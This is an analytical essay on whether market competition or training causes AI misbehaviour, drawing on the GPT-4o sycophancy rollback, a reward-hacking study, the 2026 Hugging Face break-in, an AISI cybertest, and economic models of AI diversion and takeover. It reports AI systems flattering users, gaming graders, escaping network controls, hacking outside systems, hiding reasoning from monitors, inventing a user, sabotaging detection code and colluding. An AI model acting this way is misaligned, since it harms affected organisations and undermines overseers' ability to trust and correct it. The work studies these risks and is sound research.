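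Competition can also make AI systems' tasks more dangerous. One of the harmless systems Grace imagines tries to help the Democratic Party win an election. Perhaps it could do this by placing advertisements very well, with far less ability than a takeover would require. But if the Republicans get a similar system, the Democrats' system has to beat an opponent with superhuman advertising, which is harder and may require stranger methods. The Republicans then face the same problem.

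Suppose a party needs a campaign system 1.5 times as persuasive as its opponent's to be confident of winning, and each party upgrades its system whenever it falls behind. After ten upgrades, the leading system will be about 58 times as persuasive as the first one, but neither party will be more likely to win than it was at the start. If objectives become dangerous once they are hard enough, this rivalry could push two cautious parties past that point even if neither ever wanted anything more ambitious than to win an election.

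The escalation might stop earlier. Grace expects that if advertisements became much better, the public would soon become much better at resisting them, and there may be a limit to how far anyone can persuade a voter. But some objectives are extremely hard even without an opponent. People in a world without elections or markets would still want to cure diseases, and might still build a system capable of finding the cures.

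## What misbehaviour in current models says about its causes

Today's models already misbehave, so people can study the causes in real cases. It helps to ask whether a particular behaviour would remain if commercial pressure disappeared but developers kept training the model in the same way, and whether it would remain if the pressure stayed but developers changed the training.

| Pressure removed, training kept | Training changed, pressure kept | Likely cause |
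|---|---|---|
| Remains | Stops | The training |
| Stops | Remains | Commercial pressure |
| Stops | Stops | The two together |
| Remains | Remains | Something else, or either one is enough alone |

The test identifies only the immediate cause. If it points to the training, commercial pressure may still explain why the developer trained the model that way.

### A chatbot that flattered its users

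On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

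An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 3 points above a flattering one, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score the flattering one 6 points higher. If the ratings have weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, training favours flattery when 6*w* > 3(1 − *w*), or when *w* is above one third. Suppose *w* starts at zero and three changes each add 0.15. With any two of them, *w* is 0.30 and training still favours honesty, but all three raise *w* to 0.45, so training favours flattery.

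The withdrawal was close to a real experiment on the second half of the test. OpenAI had the same customers and rivals before and after it, and going back to the earlier model produced more balanced replies. The first half is hypothetical, but a public laboratory that trained a model on the same button presses would presumably have got the same flattery. In El and Zou's sales experiment, too, training on approval produced false claims without a real rival. The training is therefore the likely cause of the flattery itself.

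Commercial pressure better explains the launch. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy, and it released the model because a small trial suggested that users liked it. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's user forum, quotes an earlier statement in which the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A company that depends on its users has an obvious reason to treat their approval as success. Still, a public broadcaster with audience targets might have made the same mistake, and user feedback also contributed to OpenAI's decision to withdraw the update.

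### From cheating on tests to sabotage

Flattery pleases some customers, but training can also produce behaviour that benefits neither the customer nor the developer. One cause is reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the training measure without doing the intended task.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, studied the side effects of reward hacking in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They started with a pretrained model, which had learned to predict text but had not been trained as an assistant. They gave it information about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in its instructions or through further training on invented documents. Then they trained it by reinforcement learning on coding exercises from Anthropic's own training, choosing ones they knew a model could cheat on. For example, a program could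 quit early with the code that signals success, so the grader counted the tests as passed.

The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it began to do much worse on separate tests of its behaviour, although nobody had trained it to do what those tests measured. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about how to hide its real aims behind a friendly answer. When they asked it to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

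Ordinary safety training, based on chat conversations, made the model behave well in chats but left much of the misbehaviour in place when it worked as an agent. Three other measures helped more:

- preventing the cheating in the first place;
- using a wider variety of situations in the safety training;
- telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these exercises, a technique called inoculation prompting.

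Inoculation prompting, which gives the model permission to cheat, reduced the broader misbehaviour by 75–90%, even though the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. The researchers think the model had come to associate cheating with being a bad actor in general, and that permission to cheat broke that association.

Of the three cases, this is the clearest evidence for the effect of training, because changing the training instructions removed most of the harm but did not change the cheating. The experiment had no customers or rivals. The result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that AI systems will do harm because it is profitable, since nobody profits from sabotaging the developer's own research.

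The experiment is weaker evidence about how often models misbehave this way outside the laboratory, because the researchers taught the model the tricks and picked exercises with known loopholes. Competition could also explain why loopholes exist in real training, since a company that needs thousands of new exercises in a hurry will check each one less carefully. However, a government ministry working to a deadline would also check less carefully, even without competitors.

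### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, the same kind of cheating did damage outside a laboratory while OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software weaknesses. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the models got around controls that should have kept them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release.

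The agents were looking for ways to pass the test, which had 898 tasks, including 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised inside OpenAI's systems. Most of the agents had already cheated to get the answer they needed. But some had read a published description of the test, and the group concluded that the grader would also check how they had found the answer, so many kept attacking Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the extra effort did not raise their scores.

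OpenAI identified four patterns behind the behaviour: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents' readiness to adopt one another's goals. It also found that complex forms of cheating became more common during one of the research model's training runs, and that the training had reinforced them.

Removing commercial pressure at the time of the test probably would not have prevented the attack. The research model was not competing for customers, and the attack set OpenAI back considerably. The company paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to sell, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

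A similar incident occurred in tests run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body with nothing to sell. The institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge 43 times. In nine of those runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left internet access on, which was its standard practice then. Commercial pressure was absent only from the testing, however, because a company in a commercial race had trained the model.

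OpenAI has begun training its models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible, but it gave no results showing what this training achieves on its own. It did measure the effect of better safeguards, and found that the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure during this test more than a hundredfold. The monitoring of models' written reasoning that OpenAI now uses would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Weak safeguards were therefore a separate cause, whatever had shaped the model's aims.

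The competition account is strongest here. OpenAI's customers had the extra protection, but these internal tests, which bring in no revenue, did not. Part of the damage fell on another company, and *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, by the economist Gabor Pinter (2026), cites the attack as an example of an externality. One team at OpenAI had noticed agents using the message board and getting onto the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident in July did not know how significant this was. A company in a race might well miss such a warning. But OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to find out what the models could do, and the British institute also ran its test with safeguards off. OpenAI does not name haste as a cause, though a company has little reason to volunteer that.

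Companies' explanations can also change. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that incidents with its models came from a misconfiguration and not from misaligned goals, then later walked this back. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed poor operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

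The change in the agents' aims gives some support to the superintelligence account. Without being asked, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began to collect access, information and passwords that might be useful to the group, which is instrumental convergence on a small scale. But the group did not behave like Bostrom's single-minded planner. Agents got in one another's way, and some refused to take part once they saw what the others were doing.

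### Low risk because of limited ability

People were able to stop all of these systems, but whether they could stop the next ones depends on why the damage has been limited so far.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was unlikely as of July. The argument rests on eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across all situations would very likely have been noticed, and that existing safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from less general misalignment.

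In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version also made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

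The reason matters because ability changes fastest. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is misaligned (a 20% chance), able to cause one (0.1%), and not stopped in time (50%). The overall risk is then 0.01%. If only the chance that the model is able to cause a catastrophe rises, to 50%, the risk becomes 5%, even though neither the model's goals nor the market has become worse.

METR examined the same models again in November, this time for the danger that AI systems might speed up AI research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again supports the judgement that catastrophic risk was low in July, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

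Some people who work with newer models are more worried. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, draws on more than two dozen sources. They described internal models that are far more powerful than the public ones and were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in tests. The sources said that models get better at gaming their rewards as they improve, and that the most advanced have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for their monitors. Many employees no longer believe that the companies can safely release these models. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want to stop training new models.

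The employees' concerns involve both accounts. Employees with direct knowledge raised technical problems and also said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage. Anthropic also said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The Hugging Face incident supports this, since the main model involved was never on sale. If Anthropic is right, removing the pressure to release models would leave much of the danger in place.

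The sources are anonymous, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter. But what they told Mills about reward hacking fits what OpenAI had published about its own models three months earlier.

### A warning that both accounts can claim

Paul Christiano helped develop the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. In November 2026, shortly after joining the OpenAI Foundation's board, he gave three public lectures in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he began with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge on Earth, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the American military.

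Christiano has also put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He sees a one-in-three chance that, on the current path, a superintelligence could be powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). If both figures cover the same period and a takeover would require such a system, they imply roughly a 30% chance that the system would take over once it exists. Both figures are one expert's judgements rather than experimental results.

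The mechanism behind the warning is close to the one in the three cases. According to Field's summary of the argument in *'Sock puppets'* (2026), training on ratings rewards a model for getting a high score rather than teaching it to help people, and more capable models are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example was the British institute's test, in which a person stood in the way of the Claude agent's task, and the agent hid what it had done and invented a second user to make its request look reasonable.

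Supporters of the superintelligence account can cite this mechanism as evidence because it doesn't require a market and gets worse as models become more capable and have more ways to deceive whoever grades them. Supporters of the competition account can also cite it, because companies chase high scores partly to sell their models, and competition leaves them less time to find and close the loopholes.

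Christiano's view partly supports both accounts. He expects fixing reward hacks and building better graders to help for the next few generations of models. This is ordinary engineering, and a race could well leave too little time for it. But he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. If he is right, ending the race would reduce reward hacking for a while, but developers could later face a form of it that they did not know how to fix.

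### The missing comparison

Nobody can measure the effect of competition by looking only at developers that compete. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risks from AI agents used inside four leading developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four compete to sell AI, and they train their models in broadly similar ways, so a fault their models share could come from the competition, the training or both. Testing the same models more often would not separate these causes. The British institute's 43 runs provide a good deal of information about Claude Mythos 5, but they cover only one model from one developer.

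A better comparison would give many teams the same pretrained model, computing budget and tasks. The organisers would randomly choose half the teams to compete for funding, which would go to whichever team scored highest by a deadline. The other teams would have guaranteed funding. Within each group, the organisers would randomly assign half the teams a grader with known loopholes and the other half a repaired version. Testers who did not know which team had trained which model would then count how often each model misbehaved.

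Suppose the results came out like this:

| | Teams with rivals | Teams without rivals |
|---|---:|---:|
| Grader with loopholes | 20% | 20% |
| Repaired grader | 5% | 5% |

Competition could still increase misbehaviour even though it seems to make no difference in these invented figures. It is most likely to do harm by leading teams to skip repairs, and the organisers prevented that by choosing the graders themselves. To test for this effect, they would have to run the experiment again and let the teams decide whether to spend time on repairs. If 80% of the teams with rivals kept the loopholes and only 30% of the others did, their models would misbehave on average 17% and 9.5% of the time, respectively. Competition would then nearly double the misbehaviour, even though it had no effect when the organisers chose the graders.

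In that case, both accounts would be partly right. The training would be the direct cause, and rivalry would explain why so many teams used it. The test at the start of this section can show that the training caused the misbehaviour, but not that rivalry led teams to use it, so the three cases are much stronger evidence about training than about markets.

Such an experiment would be affordable only with small models, and its results might not hold for systems capable enough to deceive their testers. A cheaper substitute would be to have a publicly funded developer use the companies' training methods on a model of similar ability. Events inside the companies are less useful as evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed their reinforcement learning after the incidents of 2026, but they improved their security and alignment training at about the same time. If their models behave better next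 year, outsiders won't be able to tell which change was responsible.

Misbehaviour is also hard to measure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game them. Christiano said in a lecture covered by Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, that models can also notice they are being tested and change their behaviour to suit the evaluator. A team under pressure could therefore produce the model that looks safest by training hardest on the published tests. Testers would need tasks that no team had seen and that a model could not easily tell apart from ordinary work.

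## Whether markets would restrain a misaligned AI

Tests may miss a misaligned AI, but its misbehaviour can still cost somebody money. A company loses output when its AI system works on the wrong task, and an AI that robs people today may find less to take from them later. If the AI cared about such losses, markets could restrain it even if it had the wrong goals. Two economists have recently worked out when that would happen, Gabor Pinter for AI agents inside ordinary companies and Henry Thompson for a superintelligence that no government can control.

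### An agent that wastes its owner's computers

In Pinter's model, which dates from November 2026, a company owns a fixed amount of AI capacity, *A*, and lets an AI agent decide how to use it. The agent puts some of it into useful work and diverts the rest, *b*, to a task that the owner never authorised. For example, a coding agent might work on passing its performance evaluations instead of producing the software the company needs. The owner knows what the agent is after but can't enforce how it uses the capacity. The agent chooses *b* to maximise

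*m* × Π(*A* − *b*) + ψ × log(1 + *b*/*b*₀).

Here Π is the company's profit from the capacity left for useful work, and *m* is the share of that profit the company can expect to keep, given the risk of an economy-wide disaster. The logarithm is the agent's score on the unauthorised task, which the agent weights by ψ, and *b*₀ determines how quickly the gains from further diversion shrink.

The agent keeps diverting until one more unit would cost as much in expected profit as it would add to the score. If Π′ is the marginal profit, meaning the profit from one more unit of useful work, then

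*b* = ψ / (*m* × Π′) − *b*₀,

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Suppose, with invented figures, that the company has 10 units of capacity, ψ is 4 and *b*₀ is 1.

| | Share of profit kept (*m*) | Marginal profit (Π′) | Capacity diverted (*b*) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No risk of disaster | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Risk of disaster | 0.6 | 1 | 5.67 |
| Risk of disaster, after prices adjust | 0.6 | 1.5 | 3.44 |

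Prices can raise the marginal profit in this way because people and AI work together. When agents across the economy divert more capacity, companies have less useful AI work for their staff to build on, so they want fewer staff. Wages fall until everyone has a job again. Total profits fall, but each remaining unit of useful AI work earns more because the labour that goes with it is cheaper. This gives the agents a reason to return to useful work, an effect Pinter calls price discipline.

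An agent can also have the wrong goals and still behave perfectly. If ψ were 1 or less in the example without a disaster, the agent would divert nothing, because even the first unit diverted would reduce profit by more than it raised the score.

All this depends on the agent valuing profit. Without the profit term in its objective, it would divert all 10 units whatever happened to wages. Pinter suggests that an agent might care about revenue because revenue pays for its computing budget, but such an agent would lose interest in the company once it found computers elsewhere. The agent in the model also can't copy itself, steal more capacity or stop its owner from buying less. The model therefore describes something like embezzlement well but a takeover poorly.

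### How a shared risk weakens the discipline

Pinter assumes that diversion at one company can hurt the others, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The more capacity agents divert in total, the likelier a common loss becomes. If total diversion is *X*, the probability of the loss is

*q* = 1 − e^(−ξ*X*),

where ξ measures how dangerous diversion is. If a fraction ρ of output survives the loss, the share of profit a company can expect to keep is *m* = 1 − *q* + ρ*q*.

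The loss reduces profit but not the agent's score. A coding agent, for example, gets credit for passing a test today even if a disaster later wipes out the company's income from the software. So an agent that expects other agents to divert a lot has less reason to do its own job, and when they all reason this way, they make the disaster more likely.

The same economy can then settle into very different states. In one of Pinter's examples, agents divert either about 3% or about 87% of their capacity, and either level is stable once agents expect it. There is a third equilibrium at about 35%, but a small change in expectations moves the economy away from it. His parameters imply the following figures for the two stable states.

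| Capacity diverted | Chance of the common loss | Share of profit kept | Output before any loss, compared with no diversion |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3% | 14% | 86% | 99% |
| 87% | 99% | 2% | 66% |

The agents have the same goals in both rows, so a regulator who tested one agent in isolation could not tell which state the economy would end up in.

The example is extreme, since the disaster destroys 99% of output. Pinter proves that there is only one equilibrium if

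ξ(1 − ρ)(*A* + *b*₀) / (4(1 − γ)) < 1,

where γ measures how strongly output responds to useful AI work. This condition holds when diversion adds little to the risk or when most output would survive. The feedback also disappears if the disaster would hurt the agent's score as much as it hurts profit. An agent that expected to lose its computers in the disaster would have a reason to help prevent it.

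### Buying AI and checking it

In the basic model, companies buy too much AI because each assumes its own purchase won't affect wages or the risk of disaster. When they all buy more, wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and leads agents to divert more. The extra diversion makes the common loss more likely. In Pinter's numerical example, each company installs 1 unit of capacity, but people would be best off with about 0.86.

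With two industries, the result can reverse. Suppose people want software and electronic devices together, and the device makers install more AI. Devices become plentiful and software relatively scarce, so the price of software rises and coding agents have more reason to write it. In one example, agents divert 61% of capacity in one industry and 0.25% in the other, and adding AI to the industry with less diversion reduces the total diverted. A small tax on AI capacity in that industry would do harm, while the same tax in the other industry would help. The reversal does not occur if customers can easily switch between the two goods. A government that wanted to tax AI by industry would therefore need far better data than anyone now has.

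Owners can also pay for verification, which lowers ψ in the model. Hidden tests, for example, make it harder for an agent to get credit for software that doesn't work. But more verification is not always better, because if every company does more of it, useful work expands and wages rise, which undoes part of the improvement. The lower risk of disaster may or may not make up for that.

But people do gain if companies move a little money from AI capacity to verification, at least when the economy starts from the mix companies prefer and the feedback from shared risk isn't too strong. Better-behaved agents make up for the smaller capacity, so useful output holds steady or rises while diversion falls. This is probably the paper's most practical result, but it assumes that verification makes agents care less about the score. Models that recognise tests might learn to hide their diversion instead.

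Pinter had no measurements of how much capacity real agents divert, so he asked four language models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash) for three assessments each of an imaginary population of 10,000 software companies over one year. Their central answers imply a single equilibrium, in which agents divert between 1% and 6.6% of capacity. The resulting chance of a common loss, which he defined as an event that destroys at least 5% of output, is between 0.1% and 1.3%.

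This is weak evidence that diversion is low, because the calculation used the language models' guesses about diversion without shared risk. The model's own result is that shared risk raises diversion by at most 0.13 percentage points. The language models also supplied 36 scenarios, two of which imply loss probabilities of about 68% and 83%. Pinter treats the exercise as exploratory.

### Four ways to live with a thief

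In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026, revised in June), Thompson considers an AI that doesn't care about anyone's profit or welfare. It seeks resources for its own purposes, as instrumental convergence predicts. In his example, it wants zinc for paperclips, and people own the zinc. He examines four cases, each worse for people than the one before.

In the mildest case, governments can still punish the AI, for example by fining it or limiting its electricity. The AI gains more from stealing zinc than from buying it, unless the government punishes the theft. It will therefore buy the zinc if the threat of punishment is credible. The threat is credible only if punishing the AI harms people less than tolerating the theft, so a superintelligence could still get away with small thefts.

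Next, Thompson supposes that no government can punish the AI but that people can move to the territory of a rival AI. If the local AI takes everything, people will leave with their skills and equipment. It may do better by skimming, which means taking little enough that they stay. The threat of people leaving restrains the local AI only if the rival would take less from newcomers than they would lose by staying, and if the local AI cares about its future income.

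In the third case people have nowhere to go, because one AI dominates or the AIs have agreed not to compete. Here Thompson borrows an idea from the economist Mancur Olson. A secure autocrat has an "encompassing interest" in what his subjects produce, because the more they produce, the more he can tax. Let *S* be what the AI gets at once by taking everything, *s* what it gets in each later period if it has done so, and *T* what it gets in every period by taxing instead. Restraint pays if

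δ ≥ (*S* − *T*) / (*S* − *s*),

where δ is the AI's discount factor, the weight it gives to the next period's income relative to this period's.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people produce 50 units a period and the AI can take half of this, 25 units, every period forever. If it takes everything, including their stores and tools, it gets 100 units once and nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of δ, restraint is worth 25/(1 − δ) in total, which is more than 100 if δ exceeds 0.75. If δ is 0.95, restraint is worth 500, five times as much as taking everything.

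Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because people can back it up and it has no natural lifespan. He warns against training AI systems to care only about the short term, because a short-sighted superintelligence would have no reason to leave anything for later. Some researchers have proposed such training to stop AI systems from seeking power or resisting shutdown.

Thompson acknowledges that the restraint he describes is compatible with slavery. A patient AI that owned people would feed them, educate them and give them medical care as long as this raised their output. He counts that as avoiding the worst outcome, but people would still have permanently lost control of their future, which is what Carlsmith means by catastrophe.

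In the bleakest case, the AI gets only one chance to take from people. Thompson adapts economist Peter Leeson's study of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. In his version, people make only as much zinc as they need themselves. The AI can't steal zinc that doesn't exist, so if it wants more, it has to pay in advance. It will pay if later delivery is worth more to it than what it could get by ignoring people. If the zinc would be worth 10 to it on delivery and ignoring people is worth 8, it pays as long as its discount factor for the delay is at least 0.8.

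I doubt this case is coherent. A robber who finds an empty till can order the owner to fetch the money. In this case, Thompson's AI can steal, trade or walk away, but it can't force anyone to work, even though his discussion of slavery assumes that it could.

Thompson argues that catastrophe requires three conditions at once: people can't impose credible sanctions, they have no exit, and the AI gives little weight to the future. If any one of these fails, he says, the AI won't take everything. But the conditions are not that independent, because an impatient AI still takes everything in the first period even when people can flee to a rival afterwards. In the model, people can leave because losing their zinc doesn't kill them. If the AI also took their food and land, the exit would come too late.

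### When the AI no longer needs people

Thompson's argument for restraint assumes that people produce something the AI can't get more cheaply without them. In the formula for the monopolist, this means *s*, the AI's income after it has taken everything, is lower than *T*, its income from taxing. Once the AI can farm the land and run the power stations itself, *s* may be higher than *T*.

Suppose the AI in the earlier example can earn 40 a period by using people's land and energy itself, starting in the period after it takes them. The table gives the total value of each choice to the AI. In the last row, the takeover costs the AI 200 at the start instead of bringing in 100.

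| | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tax people for ever | 50 | 250 | 2,500 |
| Take everything, with no way to replace people | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Take everything and use it without people | 140 | 460 | 4,060 |
| The same, after a costly takeover | −160 | 160 | 3,760 |

If the AI loses little by replacing people, markets fail to restrain it whatever its discount factor. If it would lose a lot in a takeover, it will attempt one only if its discount factor is above about 0.94. In that second case, a more patient AI is more dangerous, and training it to care only about the short term would help, which is the opposite of Thompson's warning.

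Thompson answers that people would still have a comparative advantage in some work. A superintelligence might be better than people at mining zinc, but its time would be worth more on problems that only it can solve, so it would leave the mining to people.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example of such trade. A person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two of the AI's hamburgers, the person gets both with the energy needed to make one. The AI gets its video by using 10 joules instead of 20. Both are better off, even though the AI makes both products far more efficiently.

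The trade saves the AI 10 joules, but the person used 10,000 joules to make the video, enough for the AI to make 500. An AI that could take the person's energy supply would therefore gain much more by taking it than by trading.

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky objects that comparative advantage doesn't imply that people can produce more with $77 worth of sunlight than a superintelligence could. The theory shows that trade is better than no trade, assuming everyone continues to exist, but not that trade is better than theft. After cars arrived, it was not always profitable to give a horse enough hay to live on. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes a passage from the same essay that adds the example of Europeans in the Americas, who could gain more from the inhabitants' land than from their labour.

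A simpler version of the objection that people sometimes give is that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, thinks the usual explanation, that ants have nothing to offer that people couldn't take, is broadly wrong. Ants could do some useful jobs in places people can't reach, but nobody can explain the job to an ant or agree on a price with it. People can talk to an AI, so trade is at least possible, but the AI might still value it less than the land and energy people use.

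A better reply to the replacement objection is that property can protect people whose work has no market value. Pensioners and rich heirs keep what they own without producing anything. AI-run companies would need property law to protect their holdings from one another, so they might not want to weaken it by robbing people. If people owned shares in those companies, they could live on the dividends.

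Still, property law has often excluded those who were too weak to demand its protection. Slaves could seldom own property, and farm animals have none. Pensioners are also protected by relatives who care about them and by younger voters who expect to grow old, whereas no AI expects to become human. The reply works best if AI systems join the existing legal order gradually, while people still have the power to enforce it.

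Pinter's model shows a milder form of replacement, in which AI agents serve their owners better but wages fall. In one example, the share of tasks that need human labour falls from 65% to 55%, while AI capacity stays the same. Output rises by about 5%, and wages fall by about 11%. Diversion falls from 11.4% of AI capacity to 6.6% because useful AI work has become more valuable. The model treats workers and owners as the same households, so it can't be used to work out what happens to workers who own no shares.

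Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people. He says it would have little reason to rob them but might harm them in other ways, such as by polluting. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and would be willing to pay more if the harm were greater. But people would have nothing to offer that a self-sufficient AI would want.

### Whether firms can be better than their members

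Some defenders of markets go further and claim that firms made of misaligned agents can be better aligned than the agents themselves. Most bakery workers want wages and the owner wants a profit, but customers get good bread because they could buy it elsewhere. By the same reasoning, an AI-run bakery that stopped baking to plan a coup would lose its customers to other bakeries, and would then have to defeat a government that also has AI.

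*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this claim. Its example is a doctor who can consult several medical AIs. Each AI aims to help patients recover but also to sell a particular company's drugs. None is trustworthy alone, but they favor different companies. If every drug company is represented, these biases cancel out, and the average of the AIs' interests matches the doctor's.

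More generally, the result requires some weighted average of the AIs' utilities to be within ε of the user's utility for every outcome, apart from a constant. The user tries all the AIs and chooses the one that serves her best. In equilibrium, she does at most 2ε worse than she would with a perfectly aligned AI.

To prove this, suppose she did worse. Any of the AIs could then win her business by behaving exactly as a perfectly aligned AI would. Since none of them does, each must prefer the present outcome or be indifferent. But her interests are close to a weighted average of theirs, so she can't be much worse off under the present outcome either, which contradicts the assumption.

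To test whether such averages exist, Collina and colleagues gave a language model 100 variations of the same instructions and had it rate ethical scenarios and films. The best weighted combination of the 100 versions had about 52% less error than the best single version on the ethical scenarios, and up to 75% less on the films. A simple average did worse than the best single version on films, so the weights matter. Because these were small variations on one model, the experiment is little evidence about whether the flaws of powerful AI systems would cancel out.

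The AIs also have to respond to one another. Collina and colleagues describe a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, in a case where the defendant is guilty with probability two thirds. Both lawyers know the truth, but each acts as if the judge hears nobody else. The prosecutor always says "guilty", which tells the judge nothing. The defence lawyer says "innocent" for every innocent defendant and for half of the guilty ones. The judge reaches the right verdict two thirds of the time, no more often than if she convicted everyone without listening. If the lawyers instead respond to each other, the theorem guarantees that she can always reach the right verdict.

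The theorem's guarantee fails if the AIs share a flaw. If every AI gives some weight to avoiding shutdown, so does every weighted average of their goals, and the user can't escape the problem by changing suppliers. Collina and colleagues also assume that she can judge correctly how well each AI would serve her, which is hardest when the AIs are much more capable than she is. And the theorem protects only the user, so competition will help her get what she wants even if it harms her neighbours.

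Inside a firm, the evidence suggests the opposite. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of them on 12 tasks. Ten were consulting jobs modelled on conduct that American federal agencies had penalised, such as a bank's discriminatory lending. The other two were software jobs, one to recommend news articles and one to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on business goals but followed Anthropic's published principles less closely. People rated the ethics of 74 of the consulting proposals without knowing whether a team or a single agent had produced them. The teams averaged 0.38 out of 1, and the single agents 0.72.

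Splitting up the work seems to have caused much of the difference. An agent that only prepared financial projections didn't consider whether the plan was ethical, while an agent working alone saw the whole plan. Some team members objected or refused to take part, but the others stopped emailing them and finished the proposal without them. Refusal by one copy of a model is therefore a weaker check than it looks if the other copies can work around it.

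The gap depends heavily on the model. With the newer Opus 4.5, it shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consulting tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis task, but stayed at 0.14 on the news task. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap in two OpenAI models. The teams had no customers who could leave, so the experiment doesn't test what a market would do. It shows that a firm can behave worse than its members, and that nobody can assume a firm will behave better than its members without testing it as a whole.

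### Collusion

Rivalry between AIs protects people only as long as the AIs don't collude. The price-fixing experiments show that models can form cartels even when each is pursuing its own profit. Copies of one model that shared a goal would have even more reason to cooperate, and a large economy might run on millions of copies of a few models.

A plot by AIs against humanity would be harder to organise than a price cartel. The plotters would have to keep it secret, and any of them could gain by reporting the others. Human coups often fail for this reason, even though soldiers have the weapons. People could assign AIs to monitor other AIs, then reward any that exposed a plot and shut down any that knew about it and kept quiet. This could work even if none of the AIs cared about people, as long as they wanted the reward and their goals differed enough.

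It would also require that people can check the reports. Two AI advisers might agree about everything people can verify within three months but disagree about what a plan will do in five years. Reputation helps if an adviser's short-term record is a good guide to its long-term honesty, but an AI waiting for a chance to seize power would take care to have an excellent record.

Collusion doesn't always make AIs behave worse. Pinter considers a single controller that directs the AI agents of many companies. This controller has more reason to divert capacity, because it takes into account that diversion lowers wages at all the companies it serves, but it also has more reason not to, because a common loss would hurt all of them. A larger controller diverts more when diversion adds little to the risk, but may divert less when it adds a lot. Thompson's monopolist holds back for a similar reason,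 since it would itself lose by ruining the people it taxes.

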